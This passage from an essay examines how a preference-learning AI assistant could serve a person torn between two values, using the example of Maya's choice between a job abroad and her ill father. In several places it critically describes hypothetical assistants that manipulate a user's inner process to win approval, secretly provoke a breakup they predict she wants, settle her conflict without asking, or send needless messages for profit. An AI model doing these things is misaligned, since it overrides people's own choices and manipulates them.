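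On the other hand, settling the conflict could make her less responsive to later events. Suppose her father's health gets much worse after a year, raising the value of being near him from 10 to 14 for her family side. With equal weights, coming home scores 7 and staying abroad 5, so she returns. If an interview had moved her weight on career to 0.7, coming home would score 4.2 and staying abroad 7. She might be right to stay abroad, but only a much greater need would bring her back.

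Neither side has measured how people's lives go. The cases of John and the would-be parent are imaginary, and they show only that ambivalence can be appropriate. They are most persuasive when both attitudes respond to real goods and the person accepts both on reflection.

### Which desires count as hers?

Swindell distinguishes two problems that are both called ambivalence. In the first, a person can't decide whether to accept a desire as her own. In the second, she accepts two desires but can't decide which to act on now. Swindell's example of the second is a person who wants both to raise children well and to have an intense career.

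Maya's dilemma about the job is of this second kind, because she accepts both her ambition for this post and her duty to her father. Questions about trade-offs are appropriate here. Her doubts about becoming a more ambitious person are closer to the first kind. Questions about trade-offs would be premature for those doubts, since she hasn't decided whether her wish to become that person should count.

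A learner with a posterior over rewards can't represent either problem, because it treats lasting ambivalence as missing information. If a person is still torn after a hundred questions, the learner can model this as a lack of evidence or as unreliability in her answers, but not as a reasonable response to her situation.

A single ranking can account for some mixed feelings. Feldman and Hazlett discuss an example from the philosopher Frank Jackson, who would enjoy wine with dinner but couldn't mark a set of logic exercises if he drank it. He ranks marking first, drinking the wine second and doing neither last. He has made up his mind, even though he gives up something he likes. Feldman and Hazlett accept that a single ranking explains this case, but they don't accept that it explains every apparent conflict.

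A vector reward has the opposite bias. It has a separate component for each motive, and the learner's task is to satisfy them all. That would suit John but serve a reluctant smoker badly, because a learner with one component for health and another for cigarettes might plan a compromise of half a pack a day.

Maya could have a column like that too. Suppose her brother has never helped with their father, and part of her wants to leave so that he has to help. She is ashamed of this spite and rejects it. A learner that infers objectives from her choices might still give it a weight of 0.1, leaving 0.45 each for career and family. If going scores 10 on spite and staying scores 0, going totals 5.5 and staying 4.5, so the motive she rejects breaks the tie. On Frankfurt's account, it should get zero weight, however strongly she feels it.

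A vector learner therefore has to determine which columns Maya accepts. It can't infer this from her choices, because a motive she rejects may still influence them.

### Helping someone who disagrees with herself

The online essay *The self-unalignment problem* argues that most plans for making AI do what people want neglect conflict within the person. Its simple model of a person has several parts with different goals, a shared picture of the world, and some process that turns those goals into actions. The essay criticizes each of three ways an assistant could try to serve this person.

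The first is to follow whatever the person's own process produces. In the essay's example, someone asks an assistant for help being more productive at work. Friends, family, sports and art all take attention away from work, so the assistant gets the person to stop caring about them. This does what the person asked but sacrifices much of what the person values. A capable assistant might also learn how the person's inner process works and alter it to win more approval, which would be a form of collapse in the person.

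The second way is to learn what each part wants and replace the person's process with a better one, such as more efficient bargaining. The essay objects that the result can conflict with how the person actually settles things. For example, someone asks an assistant to help choose where to go on holiday with a partner. The assistant simulates years of inner dialogue, concludes that the person really wants to break up, and books somewhere horrible to provoke the fight that would end the relationship.

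That assistant might be right about what the person would conclude after long reflection. The objection still applies, because the person hadn't done the reflecting and had asked only about a holiday. Similarly, a learner might correctly predict that Maya would choose to go after a year of thought. If it accepted the job for her now, she would have no chance to reach that conclusion herself or explain it to her father.

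The third way is to train a large model that represents everything, including the parts and the process. According to the essay, it's often unclear what should happen next. If designers then give every part more computing power, the parts may not grow in proportion, since some values are easier to represent than others. Salary and promotions are easy to count, but what Maya owes her father is harder to specify, so it could lose influence for reasons unrelated to how much it matters to her.

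The second objection doesn't show that a person's own process is good. Maya might put off replying until the offer expires, and few people would call that a considered choice. *The self-unalignment problem* leaves open whether a more advanced process should preserve the balance a person has now. In a comment below the essay, a reader gives another reason for caution, which is that people value thinking and arguing about values. If so, a learner that settles the matter for Maya takes away her chance to do that, even when it chooses well.

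Describing a person as made of parts can also mislead. Leontius both wanted and did not want to look at corpses, and Plato explained this by assigning the two desires to different parts of him. Feldman and Hazlett reply that one man had both desires. On their view, a system that negotiates a settlement between Maya's career side and her family side still needs Maya's agreement, because only she can give it.

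### A limit on inner conflict

*Constructive Alignment* proposes a limit on how much inner conflict a system may induce. It distinguishes four layers of preference: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and abstract values. A system meets the limit if

$$J_{\text{coh}} = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t\, D_{\text{coh}}(\theta_t, s_t) \le \varepsilon_{\text{coh}}$$

Here $\theta_t$ stands for the person's preferences at time $t$, and $s_t$ for the circumstances and the person's beliefs about them. $D_{\text{coh}}$ measures how far the layers disagree. The factor $\gamma$ is at most 1 and can make later conflict count for less. The tolerance $\varepsilon_{\text{coh}}$ is the most conflict the designers allow.

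One of the measures of disagreement the paper suggests counts the pairs of options that the layers rank differently. Suppose we treat Maya's career and family as two layers. They rank her three original options in opposite orders, so they disagree on all three pairs. If we add Go-plus, they disagree on five pairs out of six, because both rank Go-plus above plain going. The share of pairs in disagreement drops from 100 to 83 percent, although Maya is just as torn about leaving.

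Another measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, compares the probabilities with which each layer would choose each action. If career alone would choose going 95 percent of the time and family alone would choose staying just as often, the divergence is 0.71 bits. The question "Go or Stay?" had the same value for the learner that considered only those two rewards, because the two formulas are identical when the candidates are equally likely. A one-reward learner therefore favors questions for the same disagreement that this limit penalizes.

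The limit is flawed as written because the sum includes conflict the person already had, although *Constructive Alignment* describes the tolerance as the disagreement a system may induce. If Maya's conflict adds 0.71 bits a week, with no discounting, and the tolerance is 4 bits, a system that leaves her as it found her exceeds the limit in the sixth week. The system could comply by persuading her to stop caring about one side.

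Designers could fix this by counting only the conflict beyond what she would have had without the system. The paper already uses a similar comparison in a separate limit on how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences. That limit could also block a sudden conversion. The paper leaves the measures and tolerances for future work. It recommends keeping a person's options open when her preferences conflict.

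Even a repaired limit might not detect Maya's conflict, because the measure compares different layers, and her attachments to her career and her father may both belong to the identity layer. The suggested remedy may not suit her either. An overworked parent can restore coherence by cutting the long hours, which were only a means of supporting the family, but Maya values both her career and her father for their own sake.

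### Asking whether she wants it settled

Neither philosophers nor designers can say in general whether a conflict should end, so the learner could ask Maya what she wants to happen to hers. Her answer would be a different kind of evidence from another "go" or "stay."

If she says she wishes she could stop wanting to punish her brother, the learner has good reason to remove that column. If she says she just wants the whole thing to be over, she has told it that being torn is hard on her, but not which side should win. She could say this whether her true reward were career or family, so it doesn't justify using motivational interviewing to push her toward either.

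She might instead say that she would hate to stop caring about either one, which supports the several-objectives reading. Suppose her ten answers split 8–2, which left the learner with a 37 percent probability that she holds both attitudes. If people who hold both are four times as likely to say this as people with one true reward, the probability rises to 70 percent. The factor of four is an assumption, and designers would have to estimate it from people they already knew, by other means, to be in one group or the other.

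Her wish to end the conflict or keep it isn't conclusive, since she may want it over because she is exhausted, or want to keep it because ending it feels disloyal. The learner's questions can influence this answer as easily as any other, so the learner should ask on more than one day, sometimes asking whether she wants to end the conflict and sometimes whether she wants to keep it.

### When the wish is divided too

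Maya may also have mixed feelings about her ambivalence. She wants relief, but she suspects that if leaving her father stopped hurting, she would have become someone she doesn't like. According to Feldman and Hazlett, Frankfurt denies that anyone can wholeheartedly want to be ambivalent. If he is right, everyone who wants to keep a conflict is somewhat divided about keeping it. Feldman and Hazlett answer that this wouldn't show that ambivalence is bad for anyone.

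Suppose the learner assumes she has one true wish, either to get help settling the conflict or to be left alone with it. If she answers at random, it can become confident of either wish by chance, just as it could with the job. If it concludes that she wants help, it may start helping her choose, and its questions may end a conflict she never clearly asked it to end.

A vector learner would give the wish two columns of its own, one for relief and one for staying true to both attachments. It could then include an option that the other learner left out, in which Maya decides about the job and goes on caring about both sides. This option is possible because, as Feldman and Hazlett argue, a person can act without resolving their ambivalence. The scores below are only an illustration.

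| Plan | Relief | Staying true to both | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settle which side matters more | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Leave everything open | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Decide about the job only | 6 | 8 | 7 |

Unlike Halfway, this compromise has the highest weighted sum, for any weight on relief between one quarter and two thirds. This is because, on these scores, making a decision gives her much of the relief and does little harm to either attachment. If most of her distress came from her divided feelings rather than the unanswered offer, the relief score would be lower and the compromise could lose its advantage.

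The columns don't settle the question, because Maya might regard her wish for relief as cowardice and not want it to count. *The self-unalignment problem* warns that simple appeals to preferences about preferences only move the conflict up a level. There may be many stable combinations of preferences and attitudes toward them. Maya could end up ambitious and glad of it, devoted to home and glad of it, or still torn but at peace with that. Each of these would pass a test based only on whether she approved of her own state, and the learner's first few questions might determine which one she reached.

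One commenter on the essay considers this harmless. The commenter argues that many of the stable outcomes are good, that any method claimed to find a single right one must favor it at some step, and that what matters is whether people trust the process by their own standards. The reply from the essay's side is that the danger lies in starting a process nobody understands. Both points favor telling Maya, before the interview begins, how it might change her.

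If she can't say whether she wants that change, the learner has little basis for trying to end her conflict. If the learner leaves her torn, she can still settle the conflict later, but if it wears away her attachment to her career or to her father, she may not get that attachment back and may no longer want to.

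## How can a learner act while the conflict lasts?

The job offer will expire even if Maya is still undecided, so a learner that models her conflict without resolving it needs a way to choose without a single ranking of her options.

The philosopher Levi, who distinguished values that people haven't yet reconciled from values that have no unique trade-off, developed an account of how to act while values conflict in *Hard Choices* (1986). He denies that a person's competing values always combine into one ranking, as the prevailing account of choice assumes. He argues that a rational act only has to be admissible, not optimal.

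### Best on at least one ranking

In Levi's account, a person's commitments, such as loyalties, obligations and personal ideals, limit how she may rank her options but usually allow more than one ranking. If Jones owes Smith money, the debt requires Jones to rank paying in cash and paying by check above not paying. The debt doesn't settle how cash compares with check, which is different from ranking them equally. Similarly, Maya's attachments to her career and her father both put Go-plus above plain going but don't settle how Go-plus compares with staying.

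The rankings that fit her commitments are the permissible ones. An option is *admissible* if at least one permissible ranking puts it first.

These rankings have no probabilities, and Levi (2006), in *Obligation and Permission When There Is a Second Best*, argues against adding them. If a learner gave the career and family rankings a probability of one half each and averaged them, it would adopt a third ranking instead of staying undecided between the two. Levi concludes that such rankings are neither true nor false, so they can't have probabilities of being true. Someone who thinks Maya has one true ranking can reject that conclusion and treat the average as a stopgap until more evidence arrives.

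A more permissive rule, which Levi associates with Amartya Sen and Peter Walley, rejects an option only if some other option beats it on every permissible ranking. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) explains that an option can survive this rule by beating or tying each rival on a different ranking, while Levi's rule requires one ranking on which it beats or ties them all. The halfway option beats going when the options are ranked by what is best for Maya's family, and beats staying when they are ranked by what is best for her career, so it survives the permissive rule. Levi's rule excludes it because no single ranking puts it above both.

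Adding compromise weightings to the set doesn't help Halfway, because it isn't the best option at any weight. It would help a better compromise, worth (6, 6), which is best when the weight on career is between 0.4 and 0.6. The table compares each version of Halfway separately with going and staying.

| Option | Levi's rule, career and family only | Levi's rule, with every blend | Undominated options |
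|---|---|---|---|
| Go (10, 0) | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Stay (0, 10) | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Halfway (4, 4) | Ruled out | Ruled out | Allowed |
| Better Halfway (6, 6) | Ruled out | Allowed | Allowed |

Levi calls an option like Halfway *second worst*. Levi's example is a war in which one leader wants to keep fighting, the other wants to withdraw at once, and both rank a phased withdrawal in between. If both place it nearer to their worst option than to their best, no blend of their views puts it first. Other compromises can fail too, though Levi treats this condition as the exact dividing line. For example, an option worth (6, 3) is nearer to the best for Maya's career, but no blend puts it first. With these scores, a compromise can come first only if its two numbers add up to at least 10.

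### Which rankings belong in the set?

Levi wants the set to include every blend, because leaving some out would exclude ways of valuing the options for no reason. *Decision-making with E-admissibility given a finite assessment of choices* (2022) uses the same rule without that requirement. Whether Maya's set should include the blends depends partly on what she accepts. If she thinks it wrong to trade her father's care against a salary, she may recognize no blend as her own. Levi's rule would then forbid even the compromise worth (6, 6), which is a strange consequence of her objection to the trade.

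Blending is also harder if her two sides disagree about facts. Suppose her career side expects her father to recover and her family side doesn't. Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish showed in 1989 that no intermediate blend of two such outlooks preserves everything they agree on. Levi proposes separating the forecasts from the values and considering all four pairings, including her career values with her family side's forecast.

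A learner can build the set from what Maya has turned down. The 2022 paper describes a careful decision-maker who rejects an option only when earlier rejections imply that the option should be rejected. Suppose Maya's answers to the two trade-off questions about the carer and the promotion put her weight on career between one third and two thirds. Going is best if the weight is above one half, and staying is best if it is below, so both remain admissible. If the employer offers Go-plus, the dividing line moves to 0.45, still inside that range. The learner therefore leaves Go-plus and staying unranked, as Maya does when she hesitates over the better offer.

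The learner shouldn't delete Halfway, even under Levi's rule. If the employer withdraws the post abroad, only Halfway and staying remain, and Halfway is the better of the two for her career. Levi accepts that an option can be permissible in every pair but forbidden when all three are available, although many decision theorists consider this inconsistent. A learner that compares options only in pairs would therefore fail to rule out Halfway when all three are available.

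Some critics think Levi's rule takes too little account of risk. *Decision Making with Linear Constraints on Probabilities* (2013) describes an alternative from Gärdenfors that chooses the option with the highest guaranteed score across the set. If Maya's weight could be anything between one third and two thirds, going and staying each guarantee only 3.3 points, so this rule picks Halfway, which guarantees 4. If the range narrows to between 0.45 and 0.55, going and staying each guarantee 4.5, so the rule no longer picks Halfway. According to the paper, people may find this rule too pessimistic.

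The learner could sensibly use the permissive rule to decide which options Maya sees, and Levi's rule to decide which ones it may take without her. She would see Halfway and could choose it because she can't bear to let either side down completely. But the learner wouldn't impose it on her when every weighting favors another option.

Either way, more than one option remains. In *Hard Choices*, a thesis that shares its title with Levi's book, Jitendranath (2016) objects that a rule permitting any undominated option could justify deciding by a coin flip, which puts the decision beyond rational agency. But the shortlist would still be based on reasons. Benavoli and colleagues cite research suggesting that people often narrow their options first and then apply a second criterion, often with some randomness.

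### A robot that can't rank its own moves

Benavoli and colleagues apply these ideas to the assistance game by giving the robot a vector of payoffs, one for each of the human's utilities. As before, the robot can carry out a new option, do nothing or defer to the human, who keeps the status quo unless the new option is better. Because the payoffs are vectors, the robot can rank two moves only if one dominates the other. Their Proposition 5 covers four cases:

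| | She applies her utilities without error | She sometimes errs |
|---|---|---|
| Robot certain of her utilities | Deferring is never dominated | Deferring is always dominated |
| Robot uncertain of her utilities | Deferring is never dominated | It depends on the case |

This corrects a problem with forced choices, which made a person with two utilities look error-prone. If she can say that the options are incomparable, the first column applies.

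But "never dominated" is a weak guarantee. Suppose the robot knows Maya's two columns and is considering the job abroad. Accepting the job gives (10, 0). Doing nothing gives (0, 10), and so does deferring, because she stays, which is the status quo, unless the job is better on both scores. None of the three moves dominates another, so the proposition gives the robot no reason to defer rather than accept the job for her. Benavoli and colleagues explain that their results hold where one action is strictly better than the other. In all other cases, the robot remains undecided and takes no action.

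Taking no action favors one side. The robot would choose a job over staying only if the job scored at least 10 for Maya's family, so it would leave her at home even if the offer were worth 100 for her career and 9 for her family. If she already lived abroad when her father fell ill, the same rule would keep her there, because coming home is worse for her career. Her attachments are the same in both cases, but the outcome depends on where she was living when the robot started.

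Designers can detect this bias by running the rule twice, with a different option as the status quo each time. If the result changes, as it does for Maya, the choice of status quo determined it. The learner can tell her so before the offer lapses.

Benavoli and colleagues expect a robot to defer more often when it has several utilities to estimate, since it will be less certain of them. Their simulations included only people with one utility, so they haven't tested this.

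### Buying time and trying things out

Suppose the employer wants an answer in four weeks. The learner could request an extension and use the time to find out how long the contract lasts and what the doctors expect for Maya's father. The employer might refuse or offer the post to someone else, and Maya could lose the apartment she wanted. She might also be just as torn when the new deadline arrives.

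A trial would let her act before she has decided. Suppose the post abroad lasts five years and her current employer will hold her old job for six months. If she goes and returns after six months, she will have spent a tenth of the five years abroad, for an average score of (1, 9). Going first keeps both options open for those six months, whereas if she turns the post down, someone else will take it.

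A trial can be worthwhile even if it never shows which side matters more to her, because it can reveal other facts. Suppose nobody knows whether her father would cope. Living abroad is worth 5 to her family side if he copes and −5 if he doesn't, and the two are equally likely, so the average is still 0. At equal weights, living abroad is then worth 7.5 overall if he copes and 2.5 if he doesn't. That averages 5, the same as staying, so she would expect 5 from either option if she had to decide for good today. With a trial, she stays abroad if he copes and comes home after six months if he doesn't, and coming home then is worth 4.75. The trial therefore averages 6.1, about 1.1 points more than deciding today. That gain disappears if nobody holds her old job and the one she returns to is worth at least 5 points less to her career side.

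In its closing chapter, *Hard Choices* quotes the philosopher John Dewey's claim that people can gain truth only through "the adventure of experiment," but some experiments can't be undone. Maya may find another post abroad in a few years, but if her father dies while she is away, she can't get those months back. A learner that prefers reversible steps might favor going if it considers only jobs, and staying if it considers her father's health, so it should check what each step would make irreversible for each objective.

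The trial could also change Maya. She may make friends abroad and become more ambitious, and after six months, living abroad will be the status quo. The arrangement favors going if it continues unless she objects, and staying home if it ends unless she renews it. Before leaving, she could choose which default she wants and write down what would bring her home, so that she can later compare her reasons with her original ones.

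### Handing the choice back

The learner can also return the decision to Maya, with a shortlist that explains how each option would affect her career and her family. This respects her right to decide, but she may not reply in time, in which case the offer lapses and she stays.

To avoid this, the learner could ask her early on what it should do if she hasn't decided by the last day. She might tell it to accept, decline or toss a coin. A fair coin would at least give both sides the same chance, and some people in Cettolin and Riedl's experiments seemed to like leaving a choice to chance. If she can't name a fallback either, the learner will affect the outcome whatever it does. It can still warn her, well before the deadline, that doing nothing means declining the job.

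Asking repeatedly has a drawback too. Benavoli and colleagues describe a strategy they call "corporate," in which the robot proposes whatever the person is most likely to accept, however small the improvement. Over time this produces many messages, and they note that companies with pay-per-use subscriptions profit from frequent use. A company could present such a system as respectful of the user's indecision. Designers could limit the learner to contacting Maya when it has a new fact or option to report, or when a deadline is approaching.

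### Trading down from Go-plus

Another objection is that a learner without a complete ranking can make a series of permissible choices that together leave the person worse off on both scores. Suppose it has accepted Go-plus for Maya, at (11, 1), and she can still withdraw. It may exchange Go-plus for staying, because neither is better on both scores. If the employer then offers the post again without the raise or the flights, the learner may exchange staying for plain going, for the same reason. Maya has then gone from (11, 1) to (10, 0), which is worse for her career and her family.

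Maya would now give up something to get Go-plus back, and someone could then lead the learner through the same exchanges again. Some decision theorists conclude from this that a rational agent must have complete preferences. The averaging learner would avoid the trap by refusing the first exchange, since it scores Go-plus at 6 and staying at 5. But it would be relying on a ranking that Maya may not have.

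One reply is that the learner can remember what it has turned down. In *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023), Elliott Thornley proposes that an agent refuse any option it considers worse than one it previously rejected. Maya's learner could still give up Go-plus for staying, but it would then refuse plain going because it had already turned down Go-plus, which it considers better.

Thornley argues more broadly that no theorem shows an agent must maximize expected utility to avoid strategies that leave it worse off than it could have been. Many of the theorems often cited for this claim assume complete preferences, so they can't show what happens to an agent whose preferences are incomplete. The case for completeness then has to rest on arguments like the trading example, which the memory policy answers.

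The policy makes choices depend on history. Two learners with the same options and the same model of Maya may act differently because one of them once turned down Go-plus. The policy also requires a reliable record, so an assistant that loses its memory between conversations could still fall into the trap. If her father's health improves and plain going becomes worth (10, 6), the learner can accept it, because Go-plus's old scores are no longer both higher.

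In *Why Subagents?* (2019), John Wentworth gives a different reply, which is that an agent can behave like a committee that makes a trade only if no member vetoes it. Maya's family side would accept trading Go-plus for staying, but her career side would veto it, so the sequence would never begin. Such an agent has no single utility function, yet no series of trades can leave it worse off. However, the vetoes favor whatever Maya already has, as the default does in the vector assistance game.

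Wentworth later withdrew much of this defense. *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), written with David Lorell, argues that the members of such a committee can gain by making agreements in advance. Suppose Maya will face one of two requests this month, with equal probability. A weekend conference would add 3 points for her career and subtract 1 for her family, while a hospital appointment on a workday would add 3 for her family and subtract 1 for her career. If each side has a veto, she refuses either request. If the two sides agree beforehand to accept either one, each gains 1 point on average. Wentworth and Lorell argue that agents able to make such commitments will tend to complete their preferences.

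This works well for small decisions that recur, because gains and losses even out. It is less persuasive for the job decision, where Maya will live with one outcome and one side may bear the whole loss. The agreement about this month's requests also leaves going and staying unranked, because it makes sense at any weight on career between one quarter and three quarters. Further agreements could narrow that range until only one option was admissible, and if the learner made them without asking Maya, it would be settling her conflict for her.

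### Keeping both attitudes on record

To apply any of these rules, an assistant that talks with Maya has to keep a record that she is torn. *NRR-Phi* (Saito, 2026) considers someone who says they want to quit their job and also don't want to. A chatbot may treat one feeling as the real one, suggest a list of pros and cons, or ask which feeling is stronger. Even a reply that mentions both feelings doesn't give the system a lasting record of them.

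Saito's system stores each attitude separately, with its context, a weight and a flag for conflict. For example, it splits "I love them, but being with them hurts" into two records of equal weight. It can produce a single reply without deleting either record. Saito checks whether one attitude is crowding out another by calculating the entropy of the weights, which is 1 bit for two equal records. An update fails this check if it lowers the entropy by more than 0.1 bits.

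Saito made 2,740 measurements on 580 artificial states and pairs of states. The proposed update rules never failed. A comparison rule that subtracted a fixed amount from every weight failed 1.7 to 17.8 percent of the time, depending on the amount. Some of the perfect results were certain in advance, since one of the proposed rules leaves the weights unchanged.

The entropy test can also miss a serious error. In Saito's example, three records have weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Deleting the largest raises the entropy from 0.92 to 1 bit, so a system could delete the record that matters most to Maya and still pass. But if she did decide to go, shifting the weight toward her career could fail the test, so the system would need another way to record her decision. No users took part, and Saito describes any benefit to them as a hypothesis.

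*CompanionBench* (Liu, Chai and colleagues, 2026) grades how AI companions behave when a user is uncertain. One of its ten measures, "holding ambiguity," covers tolerating uncertainty and resisting the urge to fix things. Language models graded 28 agents on 20-turn conversations with 500 simulated users, in Chinese and English. The agents' scores varied more on holding ambiguity than on any other measure, ranging from 3.08 to 8.6.

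After controlling for capability, agents that were better at holding ambiguity also drew deeper disclosures from the simulated users (correlations of 0.58 in English and 0.38 in Chinese). But Liu and colleagues had designed the simulated users to withdraw when an agent judged, lectured or rushed them, so the result partly reflects that design. The rankings were highly repeatable, so the grading is consistent, but it may not match what helps people. The study had no human or counselor baseline. Liu and colleagues describe all their findings as correlational, and it remains to be shown whether real users benefit.

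A good score also wouldn't show that an agent can help someone act while they are still torn. The measure rewards being present without taking action, which may be what Maya needs on the evening she first describes her dilemma. But on the day before the deadline, she also needs to hear that the employer is waiting for an answer.
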